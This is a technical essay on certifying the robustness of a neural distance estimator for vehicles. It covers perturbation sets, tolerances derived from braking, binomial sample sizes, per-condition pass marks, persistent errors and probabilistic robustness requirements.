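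A normal distribution has no largest value, so any bounded set leaves out some noise. The recorded readings already contain scatter, so the limit has to cover the difference between a recorded reading and a later one at the same distance. This difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single reading. If the limit is 0.2%, which is four standard deviations of a single reading, at least one of the eight differences exceeds it about once in 27 sets. The rate would be about once in 2,000 sets if only the later readings had scatter. Raising the limit to 0.3% reduces the rate for the differences to about once in 5,700 sets. Drift also affects both readings, so it can change by up to 0.7% between recording and use. The 1% in the clause is the sum of 0.3% for scatter and 0.7% for drift.

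Random scatter alone would hardly justify using a verifier. The recorded inputs already contain ordinary scatter, so the error rate on a large random sample shows how often it causes a failure. A worst-case proof is more useful for drift, ageing and differences between individual sensors, because the recordings may not include the most harmful combination of these errors.

For random noise, a worst-case requirement can be much stricter than necessary. On a classifier of handwritten digits, *PROVEN* (2018) certified an average noise level of 0.0258 in the worst case and 0.0373, about 45% more, when it assumed independent random noise and accepted 99.99% confidence. Anderson and Sojoudi define a probabilistic robustness level as the largest safety margin that the output keeps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This level is never smaller than the worst-case margin, and their sampling method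 can estimate it even when the errors of different sensors are correlated.

Correlation also affects which perturbations the set should include. A plain 1% box includes cases where two neighbouring sensors observe the same vehicle, but one reads 1% too long and the other 1% too short. Shared drift cannot cause this, and each sensor's own scatter is too small to. The clause excludes such cases by limiting the difference between any two sensors' errors to 0.6 percentage points, twice the 0.3% it allows for each sensor's scatter. This limit is a linear inequality, so an engineer can add it to a mixed-integer solver's constraints.

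Even the narrower set has improbable corners. Independent scatter would raise all eight readings by 0.3% or more less than once in 10³⁹ sets, yet an estimator that fails only there would lose its certificate. An ellipsoid cuts off these corners:

eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ c

Here e lists the eight errors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and how each pair varies together. If the errors are normally distributed, setting c = 20.1 gives an ellipsoid that contains e 99% of the time. The ellipsoid is only as reliable as the measured covariance, so the box would be the safer choice if a new fault changed how the errors vary together.

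Verifiers for image classifiers have a similar problem, because some of the counterexamples they find are not really mistakes. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues describe an image of a 0 that the verifier altered until it looked like a 6, so the classifier's answer of "6" was reasonable. They checked counterexamples by hand and judged 79 of 695 (11.4%) to be of this kind for a digit classifier and 35 of 615 (5.7%) for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The paper gives the first percentage as 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.

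For the distance estimator, the equivalent is a counterexample made of readings that the sensors could not produce. An assessor could discard these after the test, but the supplier would then have a reason to dispute every failure. Restricting the perturbation set to plausible readings beforehand is safer.

### How much error can the controller absorb?

The tolerance should come from the controller that uses the estimate. Suppose the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car approaches at 10 m/s, and it can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. The controller starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 12 m, but with a new estimate every 0.1 s, the car may travel another 1 m before it reacts. If the estimate is too long by e metres, the car stops with this much room:

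12 − 1 − e − 10 = 1 − e

To keep at least 0.5 m clear, e can be at most 0.5 m, which is the tolerance in the clause. At 5 m/s, the car needs only 2.5 m to stop and travels 0.5 m between estimates, so with the same 2 m reserve, e could be as large as 1 m. An estimate that is too short makes the car brake early, which doesn't cause a collision with the vehicle ahead, so the limit on short estimates could be looser. A single symmetric tolerance is simple, but an estimator may fail it because of harmless errors.

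A perception contract is a general form of this reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a rule that assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each true state x. The rule must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every permitted environment, the estimate for state x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if every estimate lies in M(x), the whole system meets its safety requirement.

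For the distance estimator, M(x) is the true distance plus or minus 0.5 m. The braking calculation addresses correctness, and the verifier provides evidence of conformance. Because these tasks are separate, a developer can retrain the estimator without repeating the controller analysis.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. They started with a range of light levels and sun positions and estimated how large the errors in the aircraft's position estimates could be. If errors of that size could take the aircraft outside its safe corridor, they removed the environments with the largest errors and tried again. After 12 rounds, they could prove that the aircraft stayed in the corridor whenever the position estimates met the contract. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulations of the remaining environments, but left it in 8 of 10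 simulations of the removed ones. The method removed some environments with nearly ideal ambient light because glare from a low sun hid the runway markings.

This is a useful way to find the operating domain, but the proof assumes that all estimates conform to the contract. Li and colleagues required only 90% to conform, and lowered the requirement to 70% for a drone flying through gates. The perception software was far too complex for a verifier, so they measured conformance by sampling. They fitted the contract to the same samples they used to measure conformance, which makes the statistical guarantee slightly optimistic. In a separate set of 30,000 simulated estimates, 98.6% conformed, which is reassuring.

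The controller can also account for the estimator's errors. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) treats the perception error as measurement noise and designs the controller to keep the system near the states in the training data, where the error is small. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a method on simulated cruise control with cameras in different weather. The method uses data to infer which true states could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe and added 2.8% to the journey time on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the inferred set. A wider safety margin therefore helps only if the assumed limit on the error is correct.

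### How many inputs are enough?

Let p be the share of all inputs in the operating domain that the verifier would certify. The verifier certifies k of n inputs that the assessor drew at random. The exact binomial lower bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value p_L at which the chance of getting k or more certificates is exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × p_Lⁱ × (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = k to n

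C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from n. If p were below p_L, a result this good would have a chance of less than 5%, so the assessor can state with 95% confidence that p is at least p_L. If the verifier certifies every input, only the last term of the sum remains:

p_Lⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(p_L)

For a required rate of 99%, n is 298.1, so the assessor needs 299 inputs without a failure. A plan that allows some failures needs more inputs. In the table, a failure is any input without a certificate.

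| Required rate | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 10,511 |

Each additional nine in the pass mark multiplies the number of test inputs needed by about ten. Showing that at most one input in a billion lacks a certificate takes about three billion inputs without a failure. If each input takes one second to check, a single computer would need about 95 years.

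Some researchers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which is easier to calculate but needs more data. For n samples and a confidence of 1 − δ, it guarantees that the true rate is at least:

observed rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to show 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence. With an observed conformance rate of 91%, this requires about 34,500 samples, compared with roughly 8,600 under the exact bound. The difference is much larger for rare failures. Levy and Perl suggest using the inequality to plan a test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, which would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, compared with 4.6 billion under the zero-failure rule.

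With 1,000 inputs and a required rate of 95%, the exact bound allows at most 38 failures, so the verifier must certify at least 962 inputs, or 96.2%. To pass reliably, an estimator needs a true rate higher than that. An estimator with a true rate of 96% meets the requirement but would fail the test about 59% of the time, compared with about 6% for one with a true rate of 97%. With 10,000 inputs, the estimator at 96% would almost always pass too, so a developer with a narrow margin has a reason to run a larger test.

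All of these figures assume independent inputs. If the assessor takes m inputs from each journey, and the results within a journey have a correlation of r, the sample is worth only about this many independent inputs:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 journeys supply ten inputs each, and inputs from the same journey have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 inputs provide only about as much information as 182 independent ones. The clause avoids this loss by requiring each input to come from a different journey.

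### Undecided inputs and repeated attempts

Suppose that, in rain, the verifier certifies 965 of the 1,000 inputs, refutes 12 and leaves 23 undecided. The clause counts both the refuted and the undecided inputs as failures, for a total of 35. The lower bound is 95.4%, so the estimator passes in this condition.

The true proportion of robust inputs is probably higher, because some of the 23 undecided inputs may be robust. If all 23 were, only the 12 refuted inputs would be failures, and the true proportion would be at most 99.3% with 95% confidence. There is no sound basis for excluding the undecided inputs, since the verifier may have left them undecided because they are close to failing. Excluding them would give 965 certificates out of 977 inputs and a lower bound of 98.0%.

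If the verifier had certified only 955 inputs, the developer could ask for more time on the undecided ones, because a sound verifier never certifies an input that isn't robust, however long it runs. The clause should therefore set 60 seconds as a minimum for deciding whether one product passes, and as a fixed limit when a buyer compares two products.

Drawing new inputs after a failed test gives an estimator another chance to pass by luck. An estimator with a true rate of exactly 95% has about a 4% chance of passing each test this way. With five attempts on fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 20%. A developer who keeps submitting slightly different networks gains the same advantage. One solution is to halve the permitted chance of a wrong pass at each attempt, by requiring 95% confidence at the first, 97.5% at the second and 98.75% at the third. The total chance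 of a wrong pass then stays below 10% however many attempts the developer makes.

### Road conditions and the operational profile

A single rate for all driving would depend on how often each road condition occurs, which is called the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines this profile by dividing all possible inputs into separate groups of similar difficulty and giving each group its probability of occurring in use. The table shows results for the distance estimator with 1,000 inputs per condition.

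| Condition | Share of driving | Certified | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 80% | 98.5% | 97.7% | pass |
| Rain | 15% | 96.5% | 95.4% | pass |
| Heavy spray | 5% | 85.0% | 83.0% | fail |

The overall rate weights each condition by its share of driving:

0.80 × 98.5% + 0.15 × 96.5% + 0.05 × 85.0% = 97.5%

The estimator's lower bound is about 97.0%. It would pass a clause with a single limit of 95%, even though 15% of the inputs in heavy spray lack a certificate, but it fails the model clause.

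A random sample of 1,000 inputs from all driving would make the weakness harder to see, because only about 50 would come from heavy spray. Even if the verifier certified all 50, the lower bound for that condition would be 94.2%. Taking equal samples from each condition avoids this problem, and the overall rate can then be calculated by weighting each condition by its share in the profile.

That rate also depends on the mix of driving conditions, even with the same estimator. For a region where 40% of driving is on dry roads, 35% in rain and 25% in heavy spray, the same results give 94.4%. ISO (2025) treats such a shift in conditions as a robustness concern in its draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, giving the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% are male. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes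 that an automated vehicle needs probabilities for the conditions in its operating domain, not just a list of possible scenarios.

The probabilities are uncertain too, especially for rare conditions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* handles this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each one. If m of M logged cases belong to a group, the range is:

m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s)

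The assessor chooses s, which controls how cautious the range is. If 4 of 98 randomly chosen moments of driving were in heavy spray and s is 2, the share is between 4% and 6%. Raising the weight of heavy spray from 5% to 6%, and lowering that of dry roads to match, reduces the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The profile is therefore accurate enough in this case, and the problem is the poor result in spray.

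Levy and Perl also weight conditions by exposure. They divide a total permitted failure probability among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and require the weighted sum to stay below the total. This is a reasonable way to control the total number of failures, but it allows failure rates to differ widely between conditions. Suppose 80% of driving is on dry roads, 15% in rain and 5% in heavy spray. With a total of 5%, a developer could set limits of 3%, 8% and 28% respectively, because 0.80 × 3 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 28 = 5.0. People who often drive in heavy spray would face the highest risk. A separate minimum for each condition prevents this.

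Setting a separate minimum for each condition makes the overall test harder to pass. If an estimator has a 94% chance of passing in each of 20 conditions, its chance of passing in all of them is only about 29%. The developer would need larger samples or a better estimator, which is another reason to limit the number of conditions.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells, estimate how much of each cell the classifier gets wrong, and weight the cells by how often they occur in use. This gives the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They argue that it is more practical than worst-case verification because complete worst-case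 robustness is rarely achievable and every application accepts some risk.

Unlike the probabilistic measure, a verified rate doesn't show how often noise breaks the tolerance on inputs that aren't verified. Suppose two estimators both have a verified rate of 96%. On the remaining inputs, one in 10,000 noise draws breaks the first estimator's tolerance, while half of all draws break the second's. The first then fails on about four readings in a million and the second on 2%. But these probabilities hold only if the assumed noise distribution is right, and engineers usually know the limits of drift and ageing better than their distribution. The two measures therefore complement each other, and an assessor can calculate both from the same inputs.

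### A guarantee for every noise level at once

The binomial bound applies to a noise level that the clause fixes in advance. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, found a way to cover every noise level with one sample. Their method is for classifiers, and records two numbers for each sampled input: the classifier's confidence in its label, and the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Suppose that, for every sampled input with a confidence of at least κ, this smallest change is at least ρ. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

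P(smallest change below ρ, given confidence of at least κ) < ε / p_min

Here ε sets the precision, and p_min is the minimum share of all inputs that must have confidence of at least κ. The method uses the same sample to find the values of κ that meet this requirement.

The guarantee works because each choice of ρ and κ marks out a simple region on a chart of the two numbers, which contains the inputs that are confident but not robust. If the sample includes a point from every such region with a probability of at least ε, then a region without any sampled points must have a probability below ε. A sample with this property is called an ε-net. The regions are so simple that their VC dimension is only 2, so the required sample size s doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels:

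s ≥ 2 / (ε × ln 2) × [ln(2/δ) + 2 × ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))]

The method needs 31,635 inputs to guarantee a failure share below 5% (ε = 0.0025, p_min = 5%, δ = 1%), and 989,534 to guarantee a share below 1% (ε = 0.0001, p_min = 1%).

The simple zero-failure rule needs far fewer inputs for one fixed noise level and one confidence threshold. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure share is below 5% takes 90 inputs above the threshold, or about 1,800 inputs in total if only one in 20 reaches it. The larger sample lets a user choose ρ and κ after seeing the results. A buyer who wants to know how much noise a network withstands may want that option, but an assessor with a sensor specification doesn't need it.

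Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee in 230 runs on 40 image classifiers, and it held on separate test images in 211 of them. They attribute many of the exceptions to the sampling. The proof requires independent samples from the real distribution of inputs, but they had to approximate these by adding noise to a limited set of images. The proof also shows how much such a mismatch matters. If the sampled and real distributions differ in the probability of any event by at most Λ, the limit becomes:

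(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

With the smaller sample and Λ = 1%, the guaranteed limit rises from 5% to 31%. The binomial test is less sensitive because the same mismatch adds at most one percentage point to the failure share, but increasing the sample size still does not correct for testing on the wrong inputs.

The guarantee also depends on the method used to find the smallest harmful change. For the largest network, with about 9.5 million parameters, the team used PGD, which can miss smaller harmful changes. They used a formal tool on classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters, where a run took about four hours. Applying the method to the distance estimator would require replacing the classifier's confidence with another quantity. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives a related sampling guarantee that covers estimators, but for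 random perturbations instead of worst-case ones.

### When does the estimator need a new test?

A network needs a new test after it is retrained or its weights are compressed, and may need one after it is moved to a different processor. ISO recommends checking whether the network still meets the original thresholds with the new arithmetic, including any change in the order of calculations. For small rounding differences, the assessor could rerun the verifier on the old inputs with a slightly stricter tolerance. After retraining, the assessor should draw new inputs, because the developer may have used the old ones to improve the network.

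Other changes leave the network unchanged but alter what the verifier has to prove. A new sensor model could require a larger perturbation set. If a software update raised the maximum speed from 10 to 12 m/s, the car would need 14.4 m to stop and would travel 1.2 m between estimates, so the tolerance would shrink to 0.3 m. The existing certificates for 0.5 m would no longer be enough.

A change in where people drive is easier to handle. If heavy spray turns out to make up 10% of driving instead of 5%, the assessor can recalculate the overall rate from the existing results for each condition. A condition that nobody sampled, such as snow, requires new recordings. Levy and Perl would keep the permitted failure probability the same when a product is retested after an update, so that a developer can't relax the limit to suit the new version.

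## Which worst cases can a high verified rate miss?

Suppose the distance estimator has a verified rate of 99% on 1,000 recorded inputs. The assessor still doesn't know how large the error can be for the ten uncertified inputs, or whether those ten have something in common. The rate also doesn't cover unrecorded inputs, disturbances outside the perturbation set, or the effect of errors that last for many frames.

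### How large are the remaining errors?

A verified rate ignores how far an error exceeds the tolerance. Imagine two estimators, A and B, that both have a rate of 99%. On the ten uncertified inputs, A's estimates can be up to 0.6 m too long and B's up to 6 m too long. In the earlier braking example, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s and brakes when the estimate falls to 12 m. With A's largest error, it stops 0.4 m short of the vehicle. With B's, if the error lasts, the vehicle is only 6 m away when the estimate reaches 12 m. The car may travel another 1 m before it reacts, which leaves 5 m for braking at 5 m/s², so it hits the vehicle at:

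√(10² − 2 × 5 × 5) = 7.1 m/s, or about 25 km/h

A standard could also set a second, wider tolerance that must hold for every recorded input, much as the FDA bans some glucose misreadings outright. With a limit of 0.9 m, A would pass and B would fail.

The assessor could also ask how large each error could be. Anderson and Sojoudi distinguish certification, which decides whether outputs can enter an unsafe region, from localisation, which finds where the outputs can go. Researchers have mostly treated these as separate problems. With a verifier that only returns yes or no, the assessor can still find an upper limit on the error by repeating the check with tolerances of 1 m, 2 m, 4 m and so on until a proof succeeds. Because verifiers are conservative, this limit may be far above the true worst case. If an adversarial search finds an error of 0.6 m and the verifier can't prove any limit below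 6 m, the assessor can't tell whether the estimator is more like A or B.

Even the exact size of the largest error doesn't show how often large errors occur. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that, for random noise within a box, gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the probability that the output falls below any chosen value. An engineer could use these limits to show, for example, that errors above 0.5 m have a probability of at most 1% and errors above 5 m at most one in a million. The method requires a known noise distribution and is still too slow for larger networks.

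### Do the failures have a common cause?

If 1% of the recorded inputs show a close obstacle at night, an estimator could have a verified rate of 99% without a certificate for any of them. A similar average hid the pulse oximeter's errors in people with darker skin.

Verification failures tend to cluster on the same inputs. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained networks to classify handwritten digits using six certified training methods and verified each network on the same 10,000 images. At the higher of two noise levels, each network had a verified accuracy of about 94%. All six failed verification on 452 of the images, whereas independent failures would have left practically no such images. Each network failed on roughly 620 images, so almost three quarters of its failures were shared by all the others.

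Mao and colleagues found the same pattern with other verifiers, architectures and data sets, and suggested that some inputs are intrinsically difficult. This weakens the case for using a second network as a backup. If two networks each fail on 1% of inputs, both will fail on 0.01% of inputs if their failures are independent, but on 1% if they fail on the same inputs. A backup that uses a different kind of sensor is more likely to succeed where the first network fails.

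The difficult inputs may also come from the most dangerous situations. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser range readings to steer through a corner. Most of the perception error occurred near the corner, and the car came closest to a wall just after it.

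Separate pass marks protect only against conditions somebody has recorded, so the assessor should also check what the uncertified inputs have in common. If all ten show close obstacles at night, and such scenes make up 1% of the sample, chance can be ruled out, because the probability of a coincidence is about 1 in 10²⁰. The assessor could then measure the problem on a new sample of night scenes. Ten failures are too few to reveal a weaker pattern, such as a failure rate that doubles in rain.

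### What happens between the test points?

Engineers would like an estimator to be robust around every relevant input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that nobody has a formal description of the relevant inputs, so researchers usually check the neighbourhoods of the inputs in a test set instead.

These neighbourhoods are tiny. At 20 m, noise of 1% gives each reading a range of 0.4 m, out of the 25 m between the shortest and longest distances in the model clause. With eight readings, 10,000 neighbourhoods of this size fill about 4 parts in 100 billion of the input space. This figure exaggerates the gap in coverage, because most combinations of readings never occur. But a dented bumper or an unusually shaped trailer could produce a combination far from every recording.

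A small network from Wang and colleagues illustrates what a local proof can miss:

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁))

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and noise may change each by up to 0.1. At (0, 0) the output is 0, and noise can raise it to at most 0.125. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0.5, and noise can raise it to 0.7, a change of 0.2. If the requirement allows noise to change the output by at most 0.15, a verifier certifies the first input and refutes the second. An assessor whose recordings all lie close to (0, 0) would report a verified rate of 100%.

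A large random sample puts an upper bound on the share of inputs that can fail in this way, but it doesn't identify them. The sample has to be new, because a network may do well on one set of inputs by luck. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one noise level their verified rates averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

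Le and Cao then checked whether the networks with the highest rates on 50 test images also had the highest rates on another 50. The digit networks did, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311. They conclude that a network with a high rate due to luck may not keep its advantage on new data. With only ten networks, however, a correlation of 0.311 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars networks also had more similar rates, so chance differences between two sets of 50 images could more easily change their order. The experiment is a good reason to test the chosen network on many new inputs, but it doesn't establish that verified rates generalise poorly.

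Global verification does not depend on recorded inputs because it compares two copies of the network over the whole domain. Bounding each copy separately loses too much information. In the small network, each output could then be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, so the difference could be as large as 1.5. Wang and colleagues instead track the difference between the copies at every neuron, which gives a limit of 0.275, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

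*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to classifiers. Its tool handles a network with 500 ReLU neurons, or one with six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs, while the earlier tool used for comparison could handle 15 neurons. The paper's definition of robustness ignores a change of label unless the network is confident in both labels, an exception that an estimator doesn't need.

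A global proof covers stability, so it closes the gap only when combined with measurements of the true distance. For a new set of readings x with true distance y, and the nearest recorded set r with true distance y_r:

|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(r)| + |f(r) − y_r| + |y_r − y|

Suppose the global proof limits the first term to 0.1 m, the recorded errors never exceed 0.2 m, and the true distances differ by at most 0.1 m. The error is then at most 0.4 m for every set of readings close enough to a recording. Engineers could plausibly record enough readings for eight ranging sensors by moving a target through the whole range in a laboratory. A camera can produce too many different images for this approach, unless it views a simple object whose appearance engineers can calculate.

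### Disturbances outside the perturbation set

Fog, blur and changes in lighting leave the correct answer the same, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that they can change the pixels by a large amount. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model uniform haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With white haze and ε = 0.1, a black pixel becomes about 25 levels brighter on a scale of 0 to 255. A certificate for changes of up to 2 levels would cover haze on that pixel only up to ε = 0.008.

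Natural disturbances can severely reduce accuracy. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) tested an ordinary image classifier on photographs from 100 classes at five levels of disturbance. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% at the mildest level to 25.9% at the strongest with defocus blur, and from 72.3% to 19.5% with altered contrast, but only from 78.8% to 65.5% with altered brightness. According to *From Snow to Rain* (2026), networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy to natural disturbances.

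Certified training against small pixel changes helps with some of these disturbances. In a 2025 conference paper, Mao and colleagues tested their digit classifiers on 15 disturbances not used in training. Certified training often worked much better than ordinary training, but it failed on changes in brightness. The networks with the highest verified accuracy were not consistently the best at handling disturbances. A verified rate for small pixel changes is therefore a poor guide to which of two networks will perform better in bad weather.

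Their measure can also rank a less accurate network higher, because it divides accuracy on disturbed images by accuracy on clean ones. A network that falls from 50% to 45% scores 90%, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores only 80%, although it is right far more often on both clean and disturbed images. This matters little for digits, where all the networks are about 99% accurate on clean images, but more for CIFAR-10, where certified training reduces clean accuracy.

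Paterson and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness on individual images of speed limit signs. For two small networks, they calculated the lowest level of pixel noise and the lowest level of haze that caused an error. These are four of their results:

| Image | Pixel noise, network 1 | Pixel noise, network 2 | Haze, network 1 | Haze, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
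| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On images 4 and 52, the network that withstands more pixel noise withstands less haze. On the other two, the networks are equally robust to pixel noise but differ considerably in how much haze they withstand. The team picked these examples from 30 images, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

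A network can also appear robust to haze because it classifies the haze itself as the sign. Two larger networks in the same study kept recognising the 50 km/h sign however thick the haze became, because they classified even a solid block of haze colour as a 50 km/h sign.

The best way to address these gaps is to include the real disturbance in the perturbation set. Haze is well suited to formal verification because each pixel value changes linearly with ε and the whole set depends on one number instead of 3,072. Paterson and colleagues used a formal verifier to check every haze level up to a limit, and the results matched those from ordinary testing on all 30 images. For blur and contrast, they used only ordinary testing. Real haze is thicker in front of distant objects, so a proof about uniform haze covers it only approximately.

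Engineers can add sensor faults in the same way. Suppose mud makes one of the eight ranging sensors read 100 m when the vehicle ahead is 20 m away. Averaging the readings would overestimate the distance by 10 m, whereas taking the median would hardly change the estimate. A verifier could check eight additional perturbation sets, each of which lets a different sensor return any value and keeps the other seven within 1%. A high verified rate on these sets would be good evidence that a single faulty sensor can't cause a large error.

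Deliberate attacks are harder to list in advance, and an attacker who knows the perturbation set can choose something outside it. A sticker, for example, changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit of 2 levels per pixel doesn't cover it. Mao and colleagues treat robustness to such patches as a separate problem. Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people tend to expect more of robustness certificates than they can deliver, and argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

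### Errors that last

Suppose 1% of camera frames produce an error beyond the tolerance, and the car uses ten frames to decide whether to brake. The errors might be independent from frame to frame, or a single condition might cause errors in all ten frames in 1% of sequences and none in the rest.

| Event in ten frames | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong frame | 9.6% | 1% |
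| At least six wrong frames | 2 in 10 billion | 1% |
| All ten wrong | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

If the controller brakes whenever most of the frames call for it, independent errors almost never make it fail, but persistent errors do in one of every 100 sequences. Persistent errors are also more realistic, because consecutive frames share the same light, dirt on the lens and nearly the same view. The verified rate is 99% in both cases if the verifier certifies exactly the frames that stay within tolerance.

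Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, simulated a robot that scans the squares ahead repeatedly and moves only when it has enough evidence that they are free. If the noise is independent between scans, the probability of a collision during a mission is provably at most 5%, and the robot completed all 324 such missions without a collision. They then gave each square a persistent sensor bias, which more scans can't average out. The robot completed none of 54 missions, nearly always because it stopped for lack of evidence. A simpler robot that took four scans at every position completed 30 and collided in seven. The first robot still had no collisions, but the proof no longer applied, so this was observed rather than guaranteed.

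Errors within the tolerance can also do harm. If one distance estimate is 0.5 m too short and the next, 0.1 s later, is 0.5 m too long, the vehicle ahead seems to have moved away by an extra metre. A controller that calculates the closing speed from these two estimates would underestimate it by 10 m/s, so a car closing at 10 m/s would seem to be keeping its distance.

A steady bias can accumulate too. Suppose a car's learned heading estimator has a tolerance of 1° and is always off by 0.5° in the same direction. Every frame is within tolerance, but if the car steers by this estimate alone, it drifts 0.87 m sideways for every 100 m. Errors that alternated between left and right would largely cancel out. A second sensor that measures the position in the lane would correct the drift.

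The strongest protection against persistent errors is a controller that is provably safe for any sequence of errors within tolerance, as a perception contract requires. This removes the need to assume that errors are independent. But the errors must stay within tolerance on every frame, including future ones. Wang and colleagues point out that local certificates can't show that a car will avoid a collision for the next three seconds, because nobody knows the inputs yet. They therefore used a global bound for their cruise controller.

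Many perception systems are too complex for a global proof, so Geng and colleagues replace it with a statistical limit on the perception error. They use conformal prediction, which sets a limit from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the states of the vehicle, such as its position, into regions where errors are typically small or large.
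2. Record the largest error in each region during each of many complete runs, sort these values, and choose a limit near the top.
3. Calculate every state the vehicle could reach if the error in each region takes any value within its limit.

With N runs and a permitted failure probability of α for a region, the limit is the value with this rank, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

(N + 1)(1 − α)

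Because the method uses the largest error from a whole run, errors within a run need not be independent. The regions' failure probabilities add up, so to reach 95% confidence with seven equal regions, each may use 5%/7, or about 0.71%. With 1,500 runs, the rank is 1,491, so the limit is the tenth-largest value. Setting a separate limit for each of 90 time steps would instead leave 0.056% per step. The rank would then be 1,501, more than the number of runs, so no finite limit would exist.

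Geng and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred camera images. They compared the method with an earlier, more efficient one that sets limits by time. With seven regions, the calculated position ranges had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the earlier method's best result. The error limits held in 95.2% of 2,000 new runs, compared with 94.2% for the earlier method. However, the calculation took 256 hours, while the earlier method took 48, and with only two regions the ranges were much wider than the earlier method's.

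The benefit was smaller for the racing car. The calculated ranges were almost the same size, but the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20.0 to 21.0 cm. The limits held in 97.5% of new runs, compared with just under 95% for the earlier method's closest results. Dividing by state puts the widest limits where perception is worst, and it helps most when the error depends strongly on where the vehicle is.

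A 95% guarantee still allows one run in 20 to break the limits by any amount. The guarantee also holds only if the runs used to set the limits resemble those in service. For the hill-climbing car, the blur was the same in both sets of runs, so the result doesn't extend to rain or to a new controller that takes the car through different states.

### When is the worst case too strict?

Worst-case verification can also err in the other direction, by rejecting an estimator because of a noise pattern that practically never occurs. Suppose an estimator averages eight distance readings, each of which may be off by up to 1%. If all eight are 1% too long, so is the average. With a tolerance of 0.9% of the distance, the verifier would therefore refute every input, even if the original readings were exact. But if the eight errors are independent, and every value between −1% and 1% is equally likely,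 the average exceeds the tolerance only about 3 times in 100 million. With 1,152 readings, as many as there are pixels in the cruise controller's image, that would happen less than once in 10²⁰⁰ images.

A probabilistic requirement, of the kind that Anderson and Sojoudi use, avoids this. For one input x with random noise η, it is:

P(|f(x + η) − y| ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − ε

If ε is zero, this is practically the same as the worst-case requirement. If ε is one in a million, the eight-reading average would pass. The developer could then avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that robust training caused in the fuel sensor.

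A failure probability that is tiny for one frame can still produce many failures across a fleet. At ten estimates per second, with fresh noise each time, 3 failures in 100 million estimates amount to about one every 850 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have more than 1,000 failures daily. Most would last for a single frame and do no harm, so the danger again depends on whether the errors persist.

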